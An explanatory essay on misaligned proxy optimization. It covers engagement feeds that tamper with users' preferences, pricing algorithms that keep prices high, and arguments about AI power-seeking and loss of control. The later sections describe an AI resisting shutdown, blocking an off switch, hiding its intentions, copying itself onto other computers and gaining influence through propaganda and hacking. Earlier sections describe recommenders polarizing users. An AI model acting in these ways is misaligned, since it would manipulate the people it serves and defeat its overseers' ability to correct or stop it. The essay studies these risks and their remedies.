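| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |

Optimization helps the viewer until appeal reaches 5. Beyond that point, the viewer loses more from the drop in accuracy than they gain from the added appeal. The operator can't see this change in its figures, because appeal keeps rising. An operator who surveyed viewers early on would have found that more engagement made them happier, which would have seemed a good reason to continue.

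Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this. In their model, people value $L$ attributes of the world, physical limits prevent all of them from being high at once, and a system optimizes a proxy that includes only some of them. One example is a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity, and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100, so the highest possible total is 20, with each attribute at 5. A system that maximizes only revenue and engagement quality increases the total at first and then reduces it. If it gave those two equal weight and drove the others to zero, the total would be about 14. They tried every pair of attributes as the proxy, and each time people eventually ended up worse off than at the start.

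The theorem depends on two conditions:

- Changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. Formally, the set of achievable states with a value of at least $u$ must be compact (closed and bounded) for every $u$.
- At least one attribute that the proxy omits must be able to fall low enough.

Under these conditions, optimization eventually pushes value below any given level if the omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every method that drives the proxy as high as it can go, and for every proxy that increases with the attributes it includes but omits at least one.

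The video example shows why both conditions are necessary. If value were appeal plus accuracy, every split would be worth 10, and the feed could trade accuracy for appeal without reducing value. If a fact-checking rule kept accuracy at 4 or above, the feed would stop at an appeal of 6, which is worth 3.18 and still better than the starting point of 2.77.

It is less clear how closely a real feed fits the theorem. The theorem describes where optimization ends up, but no company pushes its measure to the theoretical limit, and the theorem doesn't show whether a particular feed has passed its equivalent of 5. The model's proxy also ignores the omitted attributes completely, whereas long-run watch time depends somewhat on accuracy, because viewers who feel cheated may leave. But a weak dependence may not be enough to prevent the damage. A feed that maximized $\ln(\text{appeal}) + 0.1\ln(\text{accuracy})$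 would settle at an appeal of about 9.1, where the value to the viewer is 2.11, which is still lower than if the feed had never optimized at all.

A measure can also go wrong by rewarding something that is only a means to what people want. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the system gets a large reward $M$ for reaching the real goal, but must then wait a very long time before it can try again. If the proxy gives a reward of just $M/20$ for each moment spent at an intermediate step, the best policy is to stay there forever. Time spent in an app could be such a proxy if a company originally valued it as a step towards satisfied subscribers.

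One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer is for the system to leave every omitted attribute exactly as it was, so that any gain in the proxy would be a real gain. But the system would then have to protect a long and mostly unknown list of things. In the video example, this remedy would also prevent any improvement, because appeal can rise only if accuracy falls.

Alternatively, people could keep changing the proxy, always including the attributes where a small gain currently adds the most value for the resources it uses. When appeal is 2 and accuracy is 8, an extra unit of appeal is worth about 1/2 and an extra unit of accuracy about 1/8, so appeal is a good target. At 5 each, the two are worth the same and the operator should stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this approach produces steady improvement as long as the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly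 compared with how fast people correct the proxy. With both remedies together, the process reaches the best possible state. But the operator has to notice when accuracy has become scarce. In the recommender example, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider community well-being extremely hard to measure, which is why a designer would omit it from the proxy.

### Changing the viewer

The viewer's tastes stayed fixed in that example, but a feed can change them. Suppose item N earns 0.6 clicks in every round. Item S earns only 0.4 when the feed first shows it, but it shifts the viewer's tastes so that every later round earns 0.9. N earns more clicks over one round, but S earns more over two rounds (1.3 to 1.2) and over ten (8.5 to 6).

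Reinforcement learning usually gives future rewards less weight, multiplying them by a discount factor $\gamma$ for each round of delay. Over an unlimited number of rounds, S beats N if

$$0.4 + \frac{0.9\,\gamma}{1-\gamma} > \frac{0.6}{1-\gamma}$$

which is true whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.4. A short-sighted system has a $\gamma$ of zero and chooses N.

These numbers don't measure whether the change is bad for the viewer. Item S could be an introduction to jazz or to a conspiracy theory. As Carroll and colleagues point out, engagement measures assign no value to a change in preferences, so a system that overwrote someone's tastes would still appear to perform well if that person stayed engaged. Looking further ahead can reduce neglect, since a feed that drives people away loses their future clicks, but it also lets the system gain clicks by changing people's tastes.

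### Simulations of feeds that influence their users

Researchers began testing this idea in small simulations around 2020. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked whether a short-sighted learner would remain short-sighted when its developers changed the training procedure. In one test, a program chooses each round whether to make an investment that lowers its reward by 0.5 immediately and raises it by 1 in the next round. A program that learns only from its immediate reward should never invest, and with ordinary training the programs almost never did.

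Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which developers train many copies of a program in parallel and regularly replace the worst 20% with altered copies of the best. The programs now often learned to invest, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. The measure of success had not changed, but copies that had invested in the previous round looked better when they were compared. A company that tests versions of its feed and keeps the best does something similar.

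Even without the population, a common method called Q-learning sometimes failed. It keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings in each situation, and in this test Krueger and colleagues set it to ignore future rewards. In three of five runs it still invested about 80–90% of the time. Rounds that followed an investment paid more, and because the program mostly repeated its previous choice, it usually invested in those rounds too. The extra reward therefore raised its estimate of what investing paid in the current round, although it came from the investment in the round before.

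They also built a toy news recommender that predicts which article a user will click. Showing an article to one type of user increases that type's interest in the topic, and users come back more often when the top article interests them. The recommender could therefore improve its accuracy by predicting better or by making its users more predictable. In 20 trials, population-based training improved accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also made the users' interests and the mix of users change faster. At equal accuracy, it caused more change only when accuracy was above 60%, so apparently only fairly strong predictors improved their accuracy by making users more predictable.

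Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied a recommender that could plan ahead. It made 30 recommendations to each of five simulated users, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing news source. Each user started with a given probability of clicking on each source. For a strongly left-wing user, for example, it was 40% for left-wing articles and 10% for each of the others. They also included a rule, based loosely on experiments with social media users, that seeing articles from the opposing side makes people more likely to click on their own side's.

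The recommender used Q-learning and learned a strategy with three phases. For left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session showing left-wing and centrist articles to identify the type of user. In the second quarter it mainly showed right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked on but which made them more partisan. For the rest of the session it showed left-wing articles, which now drew more clicks. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It did not polarize the centrist user, because doing so would not have gained it clicks. It used the same strategy on new users it had not encountered in training.

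Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. They test for it by asking whether the recommender would have learned to act differently if its recommendations had no effect on people's preferences. They also tried a crude alternative that recommends at random for the first third of the session and then sticks with whichever source has had the best click rate. It earned a similar reward without deliberately polarizing anyone. This suggests that even a small advantage from tampering is enough for a strong optimizer to find and use it.

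Carroll and colleagues built a simulation in which users gradually adapt their preferences to what they expect the feed to offer. Users with certain preferences were more predictable, which created an incentive for the recommender to push people towards those preferences. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning drove a group of users to one narrow set of tastes. A short-sighted recommender pushed them the same way but much less strongly.

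#### What simulated users can establish

In all three studies, the researchers built in the possibility of influence. Krueger and colleagues stress that drift occurs in their environment by construction, Kasirzadeh and Evans call their model of polarization greatly simplified, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to manipulate. These studies can't show how much any real feed changes its users, or in what direction, because that requires experiments on real feeds. They do show that standard learning methods can find a way of influencing people that increases reward, without anyone instructing them to look for one.

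*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) reviews earlier simulations and notes that modelling choices critically shape their outcomes. Real people may also resist a platform's influence. Unlike the users in the earlier simulations, those modelled in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) respond to a drift in their own opinions by consuming less of what the platform recommends. In the long run, recommendations no longer directly affect these users' opinions, and under some conditions the users are better off despite seeing less content.

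Developers also use simulated users to train recommenders, so what the simulations leave out can affect real recommendations. *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* (2026) tests its recommender in KuaiSim, a simulator built from logs of the Chinese video app Kuaishou. KuaiSim models whether users click, watch for a long time, like, comment, follow, forward, dislike or leave, but not whether they later regret the time they spent. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) uses a simulator that learns from people's histories, and cautions that it is a useful substitute for a reward signal, "not an oracle for deterministic human behavior".

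### Removing the incentive to change people

The investment test shows that keeping a recommender short-sighted takes more than setting $\gamma$ to zero. Krueger and colleagues tried to fix this with context swapping, in which several learners take turns in several copies of the environment. A learner that makes an investment moves on before it pays off, and a competitor gets the benefit. This reduced investing to nearly its normal level in the simple tests, with some exceptions, but it didn't work well in the toy news recommender, so it is unlikely to be reliable in a real one. Short-sightedness is also an incomplete solution, since Carroll and colleagues' short-sighted recommender still shifted its users' tastes.

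Another approach is to score the recommender as if it had no influence on the user. Kasirzadeh and Evans discuss a version in which developers build a model of someone's preferences, then reward the recommender for the clicks this model predicts, whatever the person does. In the earlier example, S would score 0.4 in each round because the original viewer never liked it much. N would win by 1.2 to 0.8, and the recommender would gain nothing by changing anyone's tastes.

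The weakness of this method is that people also change for their own reasons. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of a user who becomes interested in politics independently, but whose feed still shows very little of it because the model is out of date. Updating the model would fix this, but if the update relied on the user's recent clicks, the recommender could again do better on its measure by influencing the user. To avoid this, developers would have to separate the changes the feed caused from those that would have happened anyway.

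Krueger and colleagues note that removing a system's incentive to change people's preferences doesn't stop it from changing them by accident, but it also doesn't give the system a reason to keep them as they are. They think this is often better than rewarding a system for preserving preferences, since good arguments sometimes change people's minds.

#### Penalties and limits on preference shift

Carroll and colleagues instead make the recommender pay for the changes it causes. They first train a model on past interactions to predict how users' preferences would develop under a new recommender. They then compare those preferences with "safe shifts", which are changes they are willing to trust. One crude baseline is no change at all. The other is the change that would occur if the user saw randomly chosen items, which they call the natural shift. The recommender maximizes

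$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat r(u_t) + \nu_1\,\hat r(u_0) + \nu_2\,\hat r(u_t^{\text{random}})\right]$$

Here $\hat r(u)$ is how engaging the chosen items are to someone with preferences $u$. The three terms use the user's current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations. The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ were both 1 in the experiments. To score well, the recommender has to choose items that the user would also have liked without its influence.

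| Recommender | Engagement with current tastes | By initial tastes | By natural tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, reinforcement learning had the highest engagement, but the items it led people to choose would have had slightly negative value to the same people at the start. The penalty corrected this. Carroll and colleagues describe the resulting loss of engagement as slight, which is fair compared with the short-sighted recommender, where the difference was only about 8%. But engagement was about 30% lower than with unrestricted reinforcement learning, and a company that had already switched to that might not consider the loss slight.

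These figures come from training the recommender directly on the simulated users, which no real company could do with its own users. When Carroll and colleagues trained it on their learned model of the users instead, the penalty worked almost as well. They still had to assume they knew roughly how users with given preferences choose between items. A random feed may also be a poor standard for natural development, because nobody's tastes develop by watching random videos. Carroll and colleagues concede that their list of safe shifts is incomplete, so the penalty will sometimes discourage harmless or even welcome changes.

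*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how much a system can shift people's preferences instead of penalizing the shift. It compares how preferences develop under the system with how they would develop under a baseline, and caps both the total difference and the change in any single step. With a penalty, a recommender can still cause a large shift if the extra engagement is big enough. A fixed limit rules that out, but someone has to choose the limit and the baseline, and according to the paper, a suitable baseline depends on a person's culture and stage of life.

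Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest dividing the recommender into parts that represent different groups, such as users, content creators and society at large. Only the parts that don't represent users would plan ahead. They propose this as a research direction and have not tested it.

### Pricing programs that learn to keep prices high

A pricing program maximizes its seller's profit, a measure that leaves out the customers and counts their losses as gains. The program can also influence the behaviour of rival programs, which affects its future rewards.

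Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had Q-learning programs compete in a simulated market. In the basic version, two firms sell similar products and choose between 15 prices, from just below the competitive level to just above what a monopolist would charge. Each program sees only the prices from the previous period. It doesn't communicate with its rival and starts with no knowledge of the market. After charging price $a$ in situation $s$, earning profit $\pi$ and arriving in situation $s'$, it updates its estimate of the long-run value of that price:

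$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ controls how quickly new experience replaces old, and $\delta$ is the discount factor. The programs try random prices at first and gradually settle on the ones they estimate to be best.

Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome by how far profits rose from the competitive level $\pi^N$ towards the monopoly level $\pi^M$:

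$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

Here $\bar\pi$ is the average profit per firm once the programs settled down. Across a wide range of settings, $\Delta$ was between 70% and 90%. It was lower with more competitors, but still substantial with three or four firms. When the programs became more short-sighted, with $\delta$ falling from 0.95 to 0.35, $\Delta$ dropped to 16%, and the coarse list of prices could account for up to about 12 of those 16 points. Programs with no memory of past prices also gained little. These results looked like genuine collusion, in which a firm keeps its prices high because it expects its rival to retaliate if it cuts them. Calvano and colleagues reported that a price cut led to temporary punishment, followed by a gradual return to high prices.

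Later research supports the finding of high prices more than this explanation for them. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, replicated the experiment and found the same apparent punishments. They then stopped the programs from learning and tested their responses to different price cuts. The retaliation deterred only cuts that no profit-maximizing firm would choose anyway. The researchers conclude that prices stay high because the programs never try the cuts that would be profitable.

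Simpler methods can have the same effect. In *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026), programs that estimate demand and then choose the best price for that estimate can reach high prices without any threats, because their model of demand is wrong. According to a survey in *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), programs in one simple market priced competitively when they could see what every possible price would have earned, but charged too much when they saw only the results of the prices they had set. If two such programs tend to raise their prices at the same time, each one's estimate of the profit from a high price includes profit that came from its rival's high price. Q-learning made much the same error in the investment test, where it attributed the benefit of an earlier choice to the current one.

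Whether high prices come from threats or from statistical mistakes matters to regulators, even though it makes no difference to customers. Competition law generally targets agreements between firms, and here there may not even be a tacit understanding. If the cause is a mistake, better feedback might lower prices, but colluding firms might use the same information to detect price cuts.

Q-learning also may not closely represent the software that firms use. At a typical setting, the programs took an average of 850,000 periods to settle down, or about 19 months at one price change a minute, although prices started to rise much earlier. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) finds that more advanced methods using neural networks learn collusive strategies faster in some runs. Self-learning software is at least on the market, since *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*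 (2025) cites a finding that 27% of companies selling repricing software describe their algorithms as self-learning. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) summarizes evidence of higher prices in real markets.

Q-learning programs have to learn by trial and error how a rival reacts to a price cut. General language models may not need this long training period, because the text they were trained on presumably includes discussions of price wars. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had such models set prices in simulated markets. The models quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, partly because of a concern about starting price wars. Seemingly harmless phrases in the instructions also substantially affected how high the prices went.

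## Whether loss of control requires breadth and agency together

A pricing program can overcharge customers for years, but, like a content feed, it does nothing to stop its owner from switching it off. Many people think an AI system could escape human control only if it had both wide knowledge and goals of its own. The argument for this view starts from instrumental goals, which are subgoals that help with many different final goals. Whether a system's goal is to cure a disease or to make money, it will usually do better if it stays switched on, acquires resources and keeps anyone from changing its goals.

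People who notice such a system doing harm will try to correct it or turn it off, so it would have to overcome their resistance. Bengio and colleagues sketch how a superintelligent system might do this. It would hide its intentions while it gathered skills and resources, then gain influence through propaganda, bribery and hacking, and finally leave people unable to respond, perhaps by releasing engineered diseases. It might copy itself onto many computers so that nobody could switch them all off. Until robots can do most physical work, it would depend on people for electricity and hardware.

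One argument holds that loss of control requires both breadth and agency. Escaping human control takes knowledge of people, computers and institutions, which a narrow optimizer would lack. A broad system without goals would have no reason to try.

### Carlsmith's three conditions

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out a detailed version of the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He is concerned with systems that meet three conditions:

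- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: it makes plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world, and carries them out.
- Strategic awareness: those models are reasonably accurate about what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people.

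Carlsmith argues that by 2070 it will be feasible to build such systems, and that developers will have strong incentives to do so. He expects systems that never seek power in unintended ways to be much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive enough to deploy. Some deployed systems will therefore seek power, he argues, and humanity will eventually lose power permanently. He gives each step a rough probability rather than asserting them all. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) adds the precondition that some systems will recognize that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use.

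Carlsmith's three conditions do not include breadth. Advanced capability could mean exceptional skill at a few tasks, or even at persuasion alone. Strategic awareness requires knowledge from several fields, but only those relevant to power, so a system could meet all three conditions without knowing any virology or tax law.

Bengio and colleagues similarly argue that removing any one of affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence would be enough to mitigate most categories of loss-of-control risk. The words "mitigate" and "most" matter because each of the three is hard to remove completely. Even a system on a sealed computer might persuade an operator to let it out.

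### A chess engine and its power supply

A chess engine has a strong goal and very little breadth. It pursues instrumental goals, such as protecting its king, because checkmate ends the game, and keeping its pieces mobile, because this helps with almost any plan for winning. But it will do nothing to stop someone from unplugging it, even when it is one move from victory. In the formula for a rational agent, its $A$ contains only legal moves and its $P$ covers only positions on the board. The engine can't rank staying on above being switched off, since neither is an outcome in its model. A faster computer would improve its chess but would not add the plug to that model.

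Suppose the engine's developers gave it a language model's knowledge of the world and changed its goal from winning the current game to winning as many games as possible. It could then work out that it would win fewer games if it were unplugged. If it could still only move pieces, the most it could do to prevent this might be to play in a way that kept its owner entertained. If it could also send emails and run code, it would have better options, such as copying itself to another computer.

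The engine wouldn't need breadth to resist, however. Developers could train it in a simulation that included an off switch and a way to block it. The engine would probably learn by trial and error to block the switch, because doing so led to more wins, even if its model covered nothing else outside chess. To resist, a system needs a model of the world that covers the means by which people control it. Breadth makes this likely, but a system that specialized in hacking might have such a model too. Bengio and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a narrow system's domain so that it excludes expertise in areas such as persuasion and hacking.

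### What the power-seeking theorems assume

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) analyze instrumental goals mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model an agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, the actions the agent can take in each state, and the probability of each state that could follow. A reward function assigns each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time.

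Suppose that an agent can either accept shutdown, which is permanent, or keep running and then settle in any of three other states. The four final states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. Only 6 of the 24 possible orders put the highest reward on shutdown. In the other 18, an agent that cares about long-run reward will keep running. It does so because shutdown would rule out the other three states, one of which usually has the highest reward, even though survival itself is not rewarded.

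The theorems generalize this idea of shuffling the rewards. Suppose that the long-run outcomes available after one action include a copy of those available after another action, as well as some extra ones. Turner and colleagues prove that, whatever the reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. They also define the power of a state $s$ as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions:

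$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $V^*_R$ is the most reward the agent can expect if it starts in $s$, $R(s)$ is the reward for being in $s$ now, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If each reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. The state that leads to three others has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

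These results depend on several assumptions:

- The agent follows an optimal policy, although Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal in complicated environments. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to policies that systems learn in practice.
- The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can observe all of it, and the options have the necessary symmetry.
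- "Most" reward functions means most rearrangements, each counted equally. Real designers try to pick good rewards, so arbitrary ones may be a poor guide to what they build.
- For the result about shutdown, the model must represent shutdown as a state that the agent can never leave, and the agent must maximize its average reward over the long run.

None of these assumptions requires breadth. Turner and colleagues apply the theory to Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends in a single final state, but a surviving player can still reach thousands of others. Optimal policies therefore tend to avoid the ghosts, even for reward functions very different from the game's usual score. An agent could learn to do this while knowing only the maze, and it would have no tendency to protect the machine's power supply, because the game's states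 don't include it.

The theorems therefore support the first step of the argument, that goals lead to instrumental goals, and show that this can happen within a narrow domain. They don't show that an agent will take power away from people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would often accumulate resources at the expense of others, but say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power in their sense disempowers anyone else.

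### How much power an agent would seek

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that discussions of instrumental goals tend to conflate three claims. The first is that power would help an agent achieve its goals. A stronger claim is that the agent will pursue power. The argument for catastrophe depends on a still stronger claim, that the agent will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad has many uses for money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

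An AI system might have similar scruples, even if its goals were not quite what its developers intended. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but not very dangerous. Thorstad thinks the argument for catastrophe requires a system that gives far too little weight to avoiding human disempowerment, or has other goals that could outweigh it. He accepts that training can instil the wrong goal. In one experiment, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys went on collecting keys and ignored the chests. But he points out that many such examples involve very simple systems, and he thinks none shows an error nearly as large as the argument requires.

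He expects language models to make fewer mistakes of this kind because they understand what people mean. When he gave GPT-4o the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible and asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up research, it refused and explained why. This shows that a model can reject a terrible plan when someone describes it, but it is weaker evidence about what a model would do if it had tools and found a harmful shortcut itself, especially after training that rewarded results.

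Thorstad objects to the idea that breadth and agency together are sufficient for disaster. Even if he is right, both could still be necessary.

### Catastrophe without loss of control

In *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous*, the AI publication Transformer accepts that losing control depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost everything people can. But it argues that other disasters do not require AGI. A malicious expert could develop a new biological weapon using a model that was powerful only in biology. Narrow skills could also be enough for large-scale cyberattacks, or for helping an untrained person build a dirty bomb.

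In these cases the person supplies the plan and knows how to gain from it. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, had no strategy of its own, because its makers had already chosen and studied the target. A more capable AI system could give people like them a much more powerful weapon without having any goals. A careless operator could also cause harm by letting a narrow optimizer manage part of a power grid, where it might save money by cutting the reserves that the grid needs in a cold winter.

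The attacker and the AI system together have all of Carlsmith's properties, so agency is still necessary. But it matters that the agency is human, because an attacker may need materials, money and accomplices, which the police can look for, and can direct only a limited number of systems at once. The attacker might also remain able to stop the system throughout, in which case the catastrophe would involve no loss of control.

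Even if only a broad agent could escape human control, it wouldn't follow that only a broad agent could cause a catastrophe. Transformer's examples, if realistic, are evidence against the claim about catastrophe but not the claim about loss of control.

People can lose control of a program that has neither breadth nor agency, at least for a while. In 1988 a graduate student released a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. It spread across the early internet much faster than he had intended, and he could not call it back. The worm made no plans and contained little beyond ways of breaking into computers. People removed it within days, partly because it did not adapt to their efforts. A lasting loss of control would probably require a system that noticed what people were doing and changed its behaviour in response, and planning and wider knowledge are important for that.

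### Narrow agents that collude or build successors

Bengio and colleagues consider narrow agents fairly safe, but they see two risks from those that have a goal of preserving themselves. Several such agents with complementary skills could collude, or one could find a way to create a more capable version of itself.

Systems can collude without an explicit agreement. If two systems can each achieve more by cooperating in ways that harm people, they may end up cooperating just by pursuing their own goals well. The pricing programs kept prices high without communicating, although it is disputed whether that was real collusion. Escaping human control would be much harder to coordinate. In the pricing experiments, every program used the same kind of action in the same market, whereas a hacking system and a persuasion system would have to recognize what the other could contribute and exchange plans.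 A system that could do that would already be quite broad. A group of narrow agents is perhaps most dangerous when something broader, such as a language model, coordinates them.

A narrow system could also specialize in AI research. It might have little knowledge of politics or biology, but if it designed a system with that knowledge, the danger would come from the successor. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists AI systems that improve AI as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, which it describes as a system more capable than large organizations of people. The paper starts from a general system, so it only indirectly supports the idea that a narrow one could take the same route.

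The two exceptions suggest that a safety assessment should cover groups of systems and whatever they build, because a group can combine breadth and agency even if no member has both. For this reason, Bengio and colleagues consider a strictly non-agentic system the safest. Neither exception shows that a single narrow agent could take power from people.

### Why tools become agents

The independent researcher Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that Karnofsky's division of labour between tools and people is unstable, because agents are more useful than tools and learn better.

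The economic argument is that people slow things down. Suppose an AI system takes nine hours to produce a design and an engineer takes one hour to check it. If the AI becomes 100 times faster, the whole job takes about 65 minutes, with 60 of them spent on the engineer's check. Making the AI even faster could save only about five more minutes, while removing the engineer would save an hour, so the temptation to remove the person grows as the AI improves.

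People who work with an AI may also come to contribute little. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which human players use chess programs during the game. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. By about 2007, opponents were increasingly winning by exploiting the humans' mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Gwern accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

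Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to think about a problem will learn more from the same resources. For example, a drug trial that checks its results as it goes can often stop much earlier than one whose size the researchers fixed in advance. Gwern adds a simple proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can choose to only answer questions, so it can match any tool, as long as it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

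The proof compares the best possible systems and leaves out the consequences of an agent's mistakes. The examples also cover very different kinds of action. Choosing which part of an image to examine is an action in some sense, but it affects nothing outside the computer. A system could make many such choices with almost no ability to affect the outside world and no preference about what happens there. Gwern's argument about learning therefore gives developers more reason to let systems direct their own thinking than to give them control of something like a bank account.

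Another reply is that AI systems get most of their abilities from training on fixed data. Developers spent the great majority of the computing power behind early chatbots on pretraining, and relatively little on turning the resulting predictor into an assistant. On this view, agents and tools are specialized for different jobs, and the most knowledgeable part of any system may remain a predictor. The balance has probably shifted since, because developers now use much more reinforcement learning. The reply is also only partly reassuring, because if most of the work goes into the predictor, turning a finished predictor into an agent takes comparatively little more.

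### When the best plan is to build an agent

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the early paper on oracles, suggests another route in the blog post *Tools want to become agents*. If someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources they have, those resources include the tool itself, which may be the most capable thing they own. For many goals, the best plan could therefore be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This might not be explicit in the plan, which could be a complicated proposal that makes the tool an agent as a side effect. The plan could also lead people to consult the tool so often, and follow its advice so closely, that it becomes an agent in practice.

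One commenter on the post objected that a tool told to do a finite task and stop would have no reason to create an agent that carried on. Armstrong replied that a tool can suggest a plan and stop, as instructed, and the plan could still be to build an agent. Another commenter thought it more useful to define when a tool becomes an agent than to speculate about undefined systems.

The argument in Armstrong's post, that a tool might recommend turning itself into an agent, is strongest for a broad tool. Google Maps can't recommend this because it only considers routes. A tool that considers every kind of plan, and knows what AI systems can do, might well recommend building an agent. Its owner could still refuse if they understood the plan. Despite the post's title, the argument doesn't require the tool to have a goal of its own, since a search for effective plans could be enough.

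### How scaffolds turned chatbots into agents

Developers have turned language models into agents without needing a tool to suggest it. They use a scaffold, which gives the model a goal and a list of available actions, such as searching the web or running a program. After each action, the scaffold adds the result to the model's input and prompts the model again, until the model's output indicates that the task is finished. Bengio and colleagues warn that someone could turn their own Scientist AI into an agent in the same way, by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve a goal and then doing it.

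The scaffold gives the model ways to act, and its instructions give it a goal. In the simplest version, the model needs no further training. Developers have also trained models to be better at long tasks, which may make them goal-directed in a more lasting way. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that this happens whether or not developers intend it, because difficult tasks require initiative and training a system to complete them tends to make it more persistent. Unlike Gwern's economic argument, this one would apply even to a company that only wanted a more effective tool.

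Most companies do want agents. The same supplement quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicting in January 2025 that agents might "join the workforce" that year, and notes that Microsoft and Google promoted agents at their 2025 conferences. By 2026 agents were doing substantial work. Genewein and colleagues cite AI runs that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. They also cite runs that autonomously found and checked nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted patches for them. Finding such flaws is useful for defence, but it is also one of the skills Bengio and colleagues would want to keep out of a narrow agent.

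### Services instead of agents

In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler instead expected advanced AI to take the form of many services, each performing a limited task, such as translating a document or designing a component. Some services would develop new ones, so AI could help to improve AI without any single system pursuing goals over the long term. Together, the services could cover as wide a range of tasks as people wanted. Drexler thought that people could get most of the benefits of broad agents without building them, though he did not claim that such agents were impossible.

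Drexler's proposal separates breadth from agency at the level of the whole economy. It depends on people, or at least fairly simple software, deciding how the services fit together. Gwern's economic argument applies here too, since whoever combines the services becomes the slowest step. Today's systems only partly match Drexler's proposal. A coding agent combines separate tools, but one general language model usually chooses which tool to use next, and that model is both broad and, in this role, agentic.

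The economist Tobias Sytsma (2025) tried to estimate what people would give up by avoiding agents. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organization RAND, compares two imagined economies from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI makes workers and researchers more productive but never replaces them. In Agent World, AI systems can do people's jobs, including research, and owners can copy them as needed. Sytsma ran many simulations with different assumptions about, for example, how much computing power an agent needs.

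Agent World grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World on average, or 2.6 points faster at the median. Tool World grew only about 0.2 points faster than the economy would have grown without it. Tool World outperformed Agent World in about 2% of runs, all of them runs where agents were inefficient and short of computing power. The report describes Agent World's economy in 2045 as about three, 3.6 or nearly four times as large as Tool World's. A steady gap of 3.8 points would make it only about twice as large after 20 years, so the larger figures presumably reflect a minority of runs with explosive growth.

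Sytsma calculates that forgoing agents would be worthwhile only if benefits outside the model, such as safety, were worth 1.2 to 2.8 times current annual economic output. The incentive to build agents could therefore be strong, but much of this result follows from the assumptions in the simulations. Human population growth limits Tool World by definition, and agents remove that limit. Sytsma also assumes that the agents are safe and that switching to them has no major costs, so the figures are an upper bound on the benefits of agents.

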